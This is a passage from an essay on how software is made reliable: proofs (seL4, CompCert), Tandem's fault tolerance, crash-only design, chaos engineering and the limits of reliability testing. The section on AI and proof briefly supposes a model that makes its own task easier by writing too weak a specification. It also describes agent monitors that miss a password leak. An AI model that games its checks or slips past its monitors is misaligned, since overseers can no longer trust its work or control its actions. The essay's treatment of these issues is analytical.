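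Over-engineering masked many of the remaining faults. Programmers checked for conditions that should never arise, allotted more memory than they needed, and set time limits on every exchange with another program. Some systems ran "software audits", which searched the system's tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. In one kind of system, these audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. They sometimes destroyed data, which nobody noticed in a telephone exchange but would be unacceptable in air traffic control.

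Hoare thought the research on proof had been useful. It had shown why programs are easier to understand without arbitrary jumps, and had given programming languages types, which let a compiler reject some kinds of mistake. He wanted researchers to use proofs against the errors that testing is worst at catching, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes.

A post on the blog Surfing Complexity, also called *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, criticises him for leaving out the people who operate these systems and keep them running. The criticism seems fair, because pilots and engineers who work around the software's faults also help keep the number of deaths low.

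Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, went further than he had in 1996 and said that he had been "spectacularly wrong" about testing. His mistake was to treat proof and testing as rivals when each supports the other. He had expected a fatal accident to persuade industry to take up proof, but attackers did so instead, because they could exploit errors that had previously been harmless.

### What verified systems achieved

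In the same year, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for a program that people could actually use. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) proves that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires. An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use the memory and processor, so a fault there can undermine every program that runs on it.

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its proof is about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked all of it. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Each line of C therefore required about 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day of proof work. Testing and other checks had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Klein and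 colleagues still had to assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and others developed in France, addresses one of those assumptions. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can break a correct program. Leroy's group proved that CompCert's main translation stages preserve the meaning of the source. Xuejun Yang and colleagues then tested CompCert in the way De Millo and colleagues had asked for, and described the work in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed or silently produced wrong code at some point.

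The bugs that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert were outside the proved part or in its assumptions. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor had left out the limit. After CompCert's developers made repairs, the researchers found no wrong code from it in tests that used about six years of processor time. The other compilers all had bugs in their middle stages, the part that was proved correct in CompCert.

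Verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, have done less well. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Fetzer's distinction is useful here after all, because most of the bugs were at the boundary between the proof and the real machine. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for that boundary that could detect 13 of the 16.

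### AI and the price of a proof

AI has begun to reduce the work of proving software correct. Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program can check each attempt and reject any that fails, so wrong attempts do no harm. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked ordinary language models to write programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker finds much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the proof to the author. When models only had to supply proofs for Dafny programs, success had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The programs were mostly small, but models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are better read as a minimum.

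In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that his colleague Kim Morrison had Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude also proved that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original.

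That theorem is valuable, since a compression program that loses data is worse than useless. But two functions that copy their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. The tests, rather than the theorem, show that the new library does zlib's job. As models take over writing proofs, more of the human work is deciding what to prove. A model that writes both the specification and the code could make its task easier by writing a specification that requires too little.

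### What proof cannot supply

Even the specification of the division program is incomplete. A program that sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 meets the postcondition without dividing anything, because 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 < 1. The specification should also have required x and y to keep their original values. Such an omission can go unnoticed even in three lines of arithmetic, and a payroll system can contain many. Hoare acknowledged in 2009 that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification, and a proof of the Airbus braking logic at Warsaw would have confirmed that it worked as designed.

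A language model's replies have no full specification, so *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes specifying the actions an AI agent takes through its tools. It treats a run of the agent as a log of events and sets rules that the log must obey. For example, an agent may delete only files it owns, and may not give a sub-agent permissions that it lacks itself.

Some checks can take place before the agent runs. For example, if a shop's agent handles refunds, a checker can require the amount to be above zero and no more than the order total. It can require the order number to come from an earlier lookup rather than be generated by the model. It can also search the planned workflow for any path that issues a refund without first confirming that the shop has received the returned item. If the agent is instructed to issue refunds but no tool reports whether items have arrived, the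 checker can flag the gap before a customer is involved.

Other checks can only run while the agent is working. A monitor records what the agent has established and compares each proposed action with that record. In Barke and Murali's example, the agent looks up an order, checks the returns policy and then tries to issue a refund. The record shows that the customer has not yet sent the item back, so the monitor blocks the payment, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead. The guarantee comes from ordinary code around the model, so the model itself does not have to become more predictable.

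The guarantee covers only events that somebody thought to record. Barke and Murali imagine an agent with a rule about which emails it may answer. It reads a message, leaks a password and sends a permitted reply, and the monitor detects no violation. They suggest forbidding every action that the rules do not expressly allow, which would catch this leak but requires someone to list everything the agent may legitimately need to do. The result also depends on how events are logged. If an agent reserves a file and hands the work to a sub-agent, the same run can obey or break a rule against double reservations, depending on when the log records the first agent releasing the file.

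Some rules also contain words that no program can define exactly. If a rule forbids a cooking agent from serving rotten food, a second model may have to judge what is rotten, and it can be wrong. A rule that every statement to a customer must have a supporting source has the same problem. Code can confirm that the agent retrieved an airline's policy on bereavement fares, but the checker would probably need another language model to decide whether the agent's answer agrees with that policy, because that depends on what the text means.

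## The case for expecting failure and recovering from it

Jim Gray saw little hope of removing every bug from Tandem's 4 million lines of code. For a 1985 study of what still stopped Tandem's machines, which were built to keep running, he examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 systems. Those systems had run for over 1,300 years in total, and customers had reported 166 failures, including one fire and one flood. That is one failure per system every 7.8 years, at a time when conventional systems failed every week or two.

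Gray estimated from interviews that customers reported only half of their failures, so the true rate was probably about twice as high. Four large customers with careful records averaged one failure every four years. Customers reported nearly all the failures that Tandem had caused. The unreported ones were mostly due to customers' own mistakes and problems such as power cuts, since an operator who has brought down a system has little reason to tell the manufacturer.

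About a third of the failures came from new products that still had their early bugs. Gray set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between such failures on one system |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation, configuration) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
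| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment (power, communications, buildings) | 14% | 87 years |

Another 3% had no known cause, and the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

Hardware was low on the list of causes because spare parts took over when others failed. Gray estimated that the systems had about 50,000 hardware faults, and that fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Maintenance alone caused 25% of failures, for example when someone typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module on a running system. Even so, administrators made only 41 critical mistakes in all those years of operation, which amazed Gray. He didn't think Tandem could find better administrators, so he recommended machines that needed less of their attention.

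Software soon became the main cause of outages. Gray (1990), in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, attributed 62% of reported outages to software and 15% to operations. Hardware and maintenance had clearly improved in the meantime, so software could account for a larger share without having got worse.

### How a bank transfer survives a crash

The mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His model needed 20,000-fold redundancy to run for 100 years between failures, whereas Tandem managed with two of each part. Gray attributed some of the difference to better components, but most of it to design. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine. Tandem divided its systems into modules that failed separately and made each module fail-fast, meaning it either works properly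 or detects its error, reports it and stops. A spare can easily take over from a module that has stopped, but not from one that keeps sending wrong results.

Gray wanted programmers to build software in the same way. A process (a running program) is fail-fast if it checks its inputs, intermediate results and stored data, and stops if anything looks wrong. It shares no memory with other processes and communicates with them only through messages, so it cannot quietly corrupt their data.

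A system made only of such processes would rarely do the wrong thing, but parts of it would keep stopping. Tandem therefore ran important processes in pairs, with a primary that did the work and a backup on another processor that could take over. But the primary could stop with work half finished. Gray's solution was the transaction, a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Once the system commits a transaction (records the whole group as final), a later crash cannot undo it.

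Suppose a customer moves $200 from a savings account holding $500 to a current account holding $100.

1. The customer's terminal sends a numbered request to the process pair, and the primary begins a transaction.
2. The system notes the old savings balance in a log, and the primary reduces the balance to $300.
3. The primary asks for a block of memory when none is free. Because of a bug, the operating system reports success and hands over a meaningless address. When the primary tries to use the address, the system detects the error and halts the processor.
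4. Every processor regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. When the messages from this one stop, the others notice, and the customer's session switches to the backup. The backup knows nothing about the transfer.
5. The transaction system finds that the transfer never committed, and uses the log to restore the savings balance to $500. This is called a rollback.
6. The backup runs the original request from the beginning. Its own processor has memory to spare, so the transfer succeeds and the transaction commits, leaving $300 in each account.

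The customer notices only a delay. *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995) reports that a takeover usually lasted about ten seconds. The memory bug in step 3 is a real one from Tandem's operating system, described in the same paper. Without the rollback, the backup would have started from a savings balance of $300 and taken the money twice. If the primary had instead crashed after committing but before replying, the log would have preserved the new balances, and the backup would have used the number on the request to detect that the transfer was already complete.

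The backup in this example starts with no record of what the primary was doing, and Gray preferred this design for its simplicity. In a rival design, both processes execute the same instructions simultaneously, which protects against a broken processor, but a bug stops both copies. Other designs, which sent the backup regular updates on the primary's progress, worked well but were hard to program. With transactions cleaning up after a failure, an application programmer could write ordinary code and leave recovery to the system.

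### Spare code

A process pair retries an operation by running the same program again. In 1975, Brian Randell's group at Newcastle University introduced the recovery block, which keeps a second piece of code in reserve to protect against bugs that would also defeat a second run. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978, a reprint of the original paper) gives the aim as coping with leftover design errors, not just occasional hardware malfunctions.

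Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, uses sorting as an example. In simplified form, the recovery block reads:

```
ensure   the items are in order and their sum is unchanged
by       the fastest sorting method
else by  an older method
else by  a slow, simple method
else     report an error
```

The first line is the acceptance test. The program runs the fastest method and applies the test to the result. If the result fails, or the method crashes or takes too long, the system restores every changed value to what it was at the start and tries the next method. To limit the overhead, it saves a value only just before the code first changes it. If every method fails, the whole block reports failure to the larger block around it, which may have an alternative of its own.

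A backup method need not work as well as the first. If it cannot add a new item to a list, it might leave the list unchanged and issue a warning, which is a form of graceful degradation. The backup can also be an earlier release of the program. Melliar-Smith reports a suggestion from NASA staff that an aircraft could run a newer control program with better fuel economy and keep a simple, thoroughly checked one in reserve.

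The scheme can only be as good as its acceptance test. The sorting test saves time by checking the sum of the items instead of confirming that each one is still there. If a faulty method turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2, the result is in order and has the right sum, so it passes.

Shared mistakes are a more serious limitation. Let f be the rate of random coding errors, g the chance that the test misses one, and F the rate of errors from a misunderstanding that affects every method and the test. For a single block, Melliar-Smith's analysis reduces to a failure rate of f + F for an ordinary program and about g × f + F for one with a recovery block. If g is 10% and a newly written program has 10 random errors and 1 shared error per million runs, the recovery block cuts the failures from 11 to 2. If thorough testing has already reduced the random errors to 0.1, the block only cuts the failures from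 1.1 to 1.01. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks could not by themselves make flight-control software safe enough. N-version programming, which runs several versions at once and takes a majority vote, also depends on the versions failing independently.

Recovery is also harder when programs exchange messages. If one program rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must roll back too, which may force a third program to do the same. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the Newcastle group called this the domino effect, because a single error could leave every program with no safe state to return to. The group's remedy was the "conversation", in which a set of programs save their states together and none continues until all have passed their tests. Gray's transactions prevent much of this trouble by keeping other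 users away from uncommitted changes.

### Supervisors and deliberate crashes

Telephone exchanges have to keep thousands of calls going when one fails. Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for these exchanges, and according to Wikipedia's *Crash-only software*, a crashed Erlang module can restart without disturbing the rest of the program. Joe Armstrong, one of Erlang's designers, advised programmers to "let it crash". He wanted them to write code for the normal case and leave recovery to a separate process called a supervisor, because a failed process may have corrupt data and can't be relied on to repair itself.

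If the process handling one call receives a signal its programmer never expected, it crashes and its supervisor starts a fresh one. That caller may have to redial, but nobody else notices. The supervisor also counts restarts. If they exceed a set number within a set time, it shuts down its whole group of processes and then itself, which leads to a larger restart by the supervisor above it.

Every large system crashes sometimes, so its software must be able to recover from a crash. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) questions why such software should also have a separate way to shut down. It proposes software that stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. In an informal test, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but only 48 seconds to come back after a crash. Red Hat Linux took 104 and 75 seconds, respectively. Neither system lost important data.

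Designers usually add a clean shutdown so that the system can run faster. Many Unix file systems kept recent changes in memory because writing each one to disc immediately was slow. A clean shutdown saved the changes, but a crash could leave the disc inconsistent and in need of a long repair. Candea and Fox would accept a slower system if it lost no data in a crash. They also wanted the off switch to be outside the program, so that it works however badly the program is behaving. An operating system killing a process is an example.

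Expecting components to fail puts conditions on how programmers write the rest of the system. Components must keep lasting data in a separate store that also recovers quickly. A component that calls another must set a time limit and treat the call as failed if no reply arrives by then. Programmers must also mark each request as safe or unsafe to repeat. A website can fetch a shopping cart twice without harm, but if it charges a card twice, it has to detect or reverse the second payment.

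Once these conditions hold, engineers can restart one part of a system at a time. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) recover the smallest plausible set of components first and widen the set if that fails. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested partial restarts on an internet auction system. Partial restarts cured most of the failures that full restarts did, about ten times faster and with much less lost work. In Candea and Fox's prototype, restarting a component took less than a second. When restarts are that fast, it makes sense to restart a component on mere suspicion, since an unnecessary restart wastes less time than a long diagnosis. With faults present, the prototype completed 78% more requests than a version without partial restarts.

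All these methods work only if a person or a program detects the failure. Candea and Fox acknowledge that their design does not handle components that return wrong data and keep running. For example, a process that miscalculates interest but passes its own checks will not trigger a restart.

### Whether the bug comes back

A restart helps only if the program doesn't hit the same bug again right away, and Gray believed that it usually wouldn't. He called a bug a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, if it caused a failure every time the program repeated an operation. Heisenbugs, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, depend on temporary conditions, such as a shortage of memory or two processes reaching the same data at the same instant, and tend to vanish when someone looks for them. Because testers can reproduce Bohrbugs and remove them, Gray reasoned that most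 of the bugs left in a program after months or years of use would be Heisenbugs.

Gray tested this on Tandem's spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. When one of its processes detected a fault and stopped, a partner retried the operation, and Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too. Of the 132 software faults in the logs of several dozen systems, only one was a Bohrbug. The spooler was a single program in a mature product, and Gray found little else to measure. He also cited a study of an IBM operating system whose recovery routines kept the system running 76% of the time.

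Lee and Iyer had broader evidence. They studied 200 reports of processor failures from four months of 1991, all apparently caused by bugs in Tandem's operating system. Removing hardware problems, duplicates and unclear cases left 169 software failures. In 138 of these, or 82%, only one processor stopped and the system kept running. Tandem's engineers believed that customers left about 80% of software failures unreported, most of them harmless, so the true figure may have been as high as 96%.

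But only 40 of the 138 successes were clear cases of a backup repeating the failed task without hitting the bug. In 28 others, the backup did not have to repeat the task. In one of these, an operator ran a monitoring tool with a rarely used option, which corrupted the system's memory and halted the processor. The tool had no backup and stopped with the processor, while everything else moved to another processor and continued. In a further 22 cases, the process that failed was a backup. The extra code needed for process pairs had introduced its own bugs. Leaving out both groups reduces the success rate from 82% to 74%.

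The reports also show that the backup ran into the same bug in 17 of the failures that stopped more than one processor. Counting only these and the 40 clear successes, a retry worked about 70% of the time. That is a good result for a technique that Tandem had designed for broken hardware, but it is well below the spooler's 131 out of 132.

Bug reports from the late 1990s give a very different picture. They cover 139 distinct, serious bugs in three open-source programs: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database.

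| Program | Bugs | Same requests always trigger it | Depends on a condition likely to outlast a restart | Depends on a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 (72%) | 7 (14%) | 7 (14%) |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 (87%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (7%) |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 (86%) | 4 (9%) | 2 (5%) |

Many of the bugs in the first group were simple. Apache crashed when a browser sent it a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when a user asked it to count the rows of an empty table. A process pair can't help with those, because the backup would receive the same request and crash too. Other bugs depended on conditions likely to outlast a restart, such as a full disc. Only 5% to 14% of the bugs depended on conditions that a retry would probably avoid, such as the exact moment a user pressed the stop button.

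### Why the counts disagree

Field data can show a different proportion of deterministic problems than these bug reports do, because it counts failures rather than bugs. Suppose a program has nine deterministic bugs, each always triggered by a rare request that arrives about once a year, and one timing bug that causes a failure every week. Nine of its ten bugs are deterministic, but 52 of its 61 failures a year are transient. If a common request triggered one of those nine bugs, deterministic bugs could instead cause more than nine-tenths of the failures.

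People also tend not to report a crash they cannot repeat, so bug databases probably contain too few transient bugs. The spooler's log recorded faults automatically, whether or not anyone could explain them. Tandem's analysts never found the cause of 26 of the failures in Lee and Iyer's data, even though they studied the contents of memory after each failure. All 26 stopped only one processor.

The counts also use different standards. The open-source count rests on the assumptions that the user will insist on the failed request and that recovery will restore the program's memory exactly. Lee and Iyer counted any failure that the system survived. By the stricter open-source standard, only about 29% of the Tandem faults would be transient. But that standard underestimates what an ordinary restart can fix, because a restart does not restore everything. A restart frees the memory that an ageing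 program has used up, whereas a recovery that preserves all the program's data also preserves the shortage. Web administrators at the time routinely restarted parts of Apache for this reason.

A deterministic bug can also be hard to trigger twice. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. They classed 74% as deterministic, because the right events in the right order would always reproduce them. But 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and in most of those the order mattered. In one, a user uploaded a file and then added to it, and afterwards a new machine joined the system. Each step was harmless alone, but together they caused the system to fail to copy the file to the new machine, which left the data at risk. A restart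 may break such a sequence if it clears away what the earlier steps left behind, but it will reload any bad data they left on disc.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. Tandem tested its operating system more thoroughly than most firms test their programs, and an operating system works closely with hardware, where timing matters more. Gray's claim was about software that had been in use for months or years, while the open-source projects were adding features quickly. The proportion of deterministic bugs in Apache and MySQL stayed about the same from one release to the next. Restarting therefore works well for old, stable code but poorly for bugs introduced by a recent update. An AI agent may succeed on a second attempt for a different reason, because its model chooses words partly at random.

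Restarts can also make it easier to live with known bugs. In Lee and Iyer's data, 72% of the software failures with an identified cause came from bugs that someone had already reported. Some customers hadn't installed the repair because they feared it would cause new problems, which fit Adams's advice to leave most bugs alone until they cause a failure. Lee and Iyer calculated that preventing all these repeats would triple the average time between system failures due to software. Adams's advice may suit a single customer, but across all of Tandem's customers, waiting led to many repeat failures.

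### Recovery code that seldom runs

Code for handling errors runs only when something goes wrong, so everyday use tests it less than the rest of a program. Of the 198 failures Yuan and colleagues studied, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they cut off all or most users or lost most of the data. All five systems were designed to survive the loss of a machine, but in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

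Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8%, it shut down the whole system over a minor error because the programmer had handled a broad class of errors with one drastic response. In 2%, the programmer had left a note to finish the code later, and in one of these cases the unfinished code brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Another 23% of the failures came from error-handling code so faulty that running each line once in a test would have exposed the problem. Simple tests could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

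The database HBase, for example, splits a table that grows too large. In one failure, it deleted its record of the old table, and then the split failed. The code wrote "split failed" in the log and did nothing else, so the data was lost. The fix was to retry the split.

In another case, the recovery system caused the loss. The file system HDFS keeps several copies of each data block and stops using any copy that a user's machine reports as corrupt. One machine had faulty memory, so almost every block it read looked corrupt. HDFS accepted the machine's reports without checking the copies and marked intact data as unrecoverable for every user.

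Yuan and colleagues point out that their sample of catastrophic failures leaves out the errors that the systems handled properly, so these figures do not show that error-handling code usually fails. Nobody knows how many errors were handled properly, but there were probably a great many, because machines in large data centres break down regularly. The mistakes were easy to find, though, and that counts against the developers. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that scans code for the three elementary mistakes and ran it on nine systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it reported.

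Candea and Fox had foreseen the danger. In a crash-only system, recovery code runs every time the system starts, so its bugs should show up early. This helps mainly with startup code, and it would not have helped HBase, whose faulty code ran only when a split failed. Starting a service is also risky. It was one of the events needed to trigger 58% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, although that figure includes starting rarely used features as well as restarting after a crash.

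### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers can test recovery code more often by causing failures themselves. Netflix began doing this around 2010 with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are at their desks. Programmers who know that any server may be shut down have a strong reason to write code that can handle the loss. Google's planned outages of Chubby had a similar effect on the teams that relied on it.

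Netflix's engineers developed the practice into a series of experiments they called chaos engineering. In each one, they choose a measure of whether customers are getting what they want, such as the number of videos started per second. They predict that it will hold steady if a particular component fails, then make that component fail for a small share of users and compare those users with the rest. If the measure drops, they stop the experiment, having found a weakness while it affects few people.

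Random failures are a good test of common emergencies such as the loss of a server, but they seldom reach code that runs only in rare circumstances. Suppose faulty error-handling code runs only if a server dies during a particular 50 milliseconds of each hour. A randomly timed shutdown has a 1 in 72,000 chance of hitting that moment. A team that shut down the server at a random time every hour would take about eight years, on average, to find the bug.

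Hadoop, the family of software that includes HDFS, already had a tool for injecting errors, and the failures Yuan and colleagues studied were probably the ones it had missed. About 38% of them occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting instead from each piece of error-handling code and writing a test that forces it to run. This is often practical on a small scale, since 98% of the failures could be reproduced with three machines or fewer.

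The two methods find different problems. A test written for one piece of code will not show that five services all depend on the same forgotten server, but shutting that server down will. Netflix can shut down servers that customers are using because the worst likely result is an interrupted film, but a hospital could not do the same with infusion pumps connected to patients.

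## The case for a stricter standard where failure can kill

Shipping early, fixing what breaks and rehearsing recovery work only when failures are tolerable. Safety engineers argue that a reactor or an airliner has to be safe before its first serious failure. Nancy Leveson, who has studied accidents involving computers since the 1980s, calls the alternative "fly-fix-fly", which means running the system until an accident happens and then repairing whatever caused it. *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post on her work, explains that she thinks this is not good enough for nuclear weapons, reactors and air traffic control, because a single accident could be very severe.

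Leveson starts with the events that must never happen. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, one such event was methyl isocyanate coming into contact with water. Engineers then look for ways that equipment, software, operators and managers could together cause such an event, and change the design to prevent them.

### Targets and levels of rigour

Aviation regulators' standard is that a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider whether such an extreme figure is necessary. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies perhaps 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere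 in the fleet. If each aircraft has ten such systems, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's lifetime is one. With a target of one failure in 10 million hours, it would be a hundred.

How much care regulators demand of software depends on the worst harm its failure could cause. The last column of the table below shows the number of objectives that developers must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airliner software.

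| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | none | E | 0 |

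One objective is to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. Someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the objectives at level A and two at level D. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking logic of the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw allowed reverse thrust only if its weight had compressed both the left and right landing gear. Three tests cover that rule: both compressed, only the left, and only the right. The logic would have passed all three, because the mistake was in the rule. Such testing is expensive, and there is little evidence of how many dangerous faults it prevents.

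IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, a level 1 function may fail on up to one demand in 10, and a level 4 function on no more than one in 10,000. Developers must use more rigorous methods at each higher level.

Neither DO-178 nor IEC 61508 shows that its methods achieve the target failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation target of one in a billion excluded software faults. An earlier version of DO-178 set no failure rate for software because methods of estimating one "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level required. Littlewood and Strigini read this as an admission that a very low failure rate is necessary, that nobody can demonstrate it, and that regulators will therefore accept something weaker. Some readers called that a caricature.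 When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended methods implies about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at level 4, while another concedes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

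### How long a test would have to run

The rule that n failure-free runs put the failure rate below about 3/n also works for hours of operation, and it follows from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant average rate λ, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Suppose it completes a test of T hours without failing. Any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely is implausible, so the highest plausible rate satisfies

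e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/T

If a system runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer has to run it for 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, and the test must last 4.7 billion hours in total.

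Testing many copies of a system at once can still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average. To also distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse, engineers would have to wait for the third failure, after about 342 years. They can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such equipment.

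Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different statistical argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for T hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another T hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that observer should put the chance of it lasting a million more at about 0.1%. Anyone who expects it to last a million hours after such a test must have already believed it would before the test, and needs other evidence for that belief.

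Engineers normally fix the faults they find, so they might hope to predict a program's future reliability from its improvement so far. Littlewood and Strigini tried this with the failure records of a military-style command and control system. Testers had run the system for 22 times its current estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. Adams's figures imply the same kind of diminishing return. Butler and Finelli applied a similar model to a small experimental program and estimated that programmers would have to remove 17 bugs before it failed less than once in a billion hours. Finding the last bug would take 42 years, even if the program received only one input a minute in service and testers could run it a thousand times faster.

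That calculation also assumes that every repair works, but Adams found that some do not. In a safety-critical program, a bad repair could do unlimited harm, and the only direct way to rule one out is another long run without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers let engineers simulate far more operating time than before. But a simulated test is useful only if the simulation resembles the real world and the program that checks the results detects every wrong one. After billions of simulated hours, doubts about these two conditions can matter more than the number of hours.

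### Why spare versions do not shorten the test

N-version programming uses a majority vote among several programs to give software the redundancy that spare parts give hardware. Butler and Finelli suppose that each of three programs runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, at least two are wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion, or roughly once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then test each program separately for a practical length of time and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

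The calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. Experiments have found that separately written programs do share failures, but Butler and Finelli's objection does not depend on those results.

If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and two failed together once in 10 million hours, joint failures would be hundreds of times more frequent than independence predicts. Yet a 100-year test would have a better than 90% chance of revealing none, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. To measure joint failures directly, they would have to test the complete system for as long as if it had no redundancy. A feasible experiment can therefore show that versions fail together too often, but not that they do so rarely enough to support a one-in-a-billion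 claim.

Voting may well make the system safer. Butler and Finelli deny only that experiments can establish how much safer it is at this level, or how voting compares with formal proof.

### What other evidence can add

Some complex systems have been very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But their operators knew this only after running many copies for a long time, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow a safety-critical system before any copy is in use.

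A developer's record gives some evidence of whether its next product will be reliable enough. If a method has succeeded in all n past uses, and there was no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance. They ask whether, and how closely, software that lands an aircraft automatically resembles software that controls it throughout the flight.

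Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce mistakes in proofs, but like Fetzer they worried about the gap between a proof and the real machine. In 1993 they thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they could not name any where it already did. The seL4 kernel suggests they were right to leave the possibility open.

A long test of a product from a successful developer justifies more confidence than either the test or the developer's record alone. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the gain is modest, and that the combined evidence still falls several orders of magnitude short of supporting the most demanding reliability targets.

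Their 2011 article adds a more promising idea, which is to estimate the chance that a program has no faults. Reviews and proofs are better evidence for this than for any particular failure rate. If engineers are 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however many hours the fleet flies. For the fleet of 1,000 airliners, that is lower than the 10% risk from a program that fails once in a billion hours. But 99% is also hard to justify, because by the formula for a developer's record it would take 98 perfect programs in a row.

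What to do about this is partly a political choice. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less demanding target for a new system, at least in its early years, or decide not to use it. They see the limits of testing as a reason to collect better evidence and to design systems that need less of it. They reject the reading of some engineers, who have cited their work to defend the existing standards on the grounds that nobody can reasonably demand an impossible demonstration.

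### Six overdoses from a reliable machine

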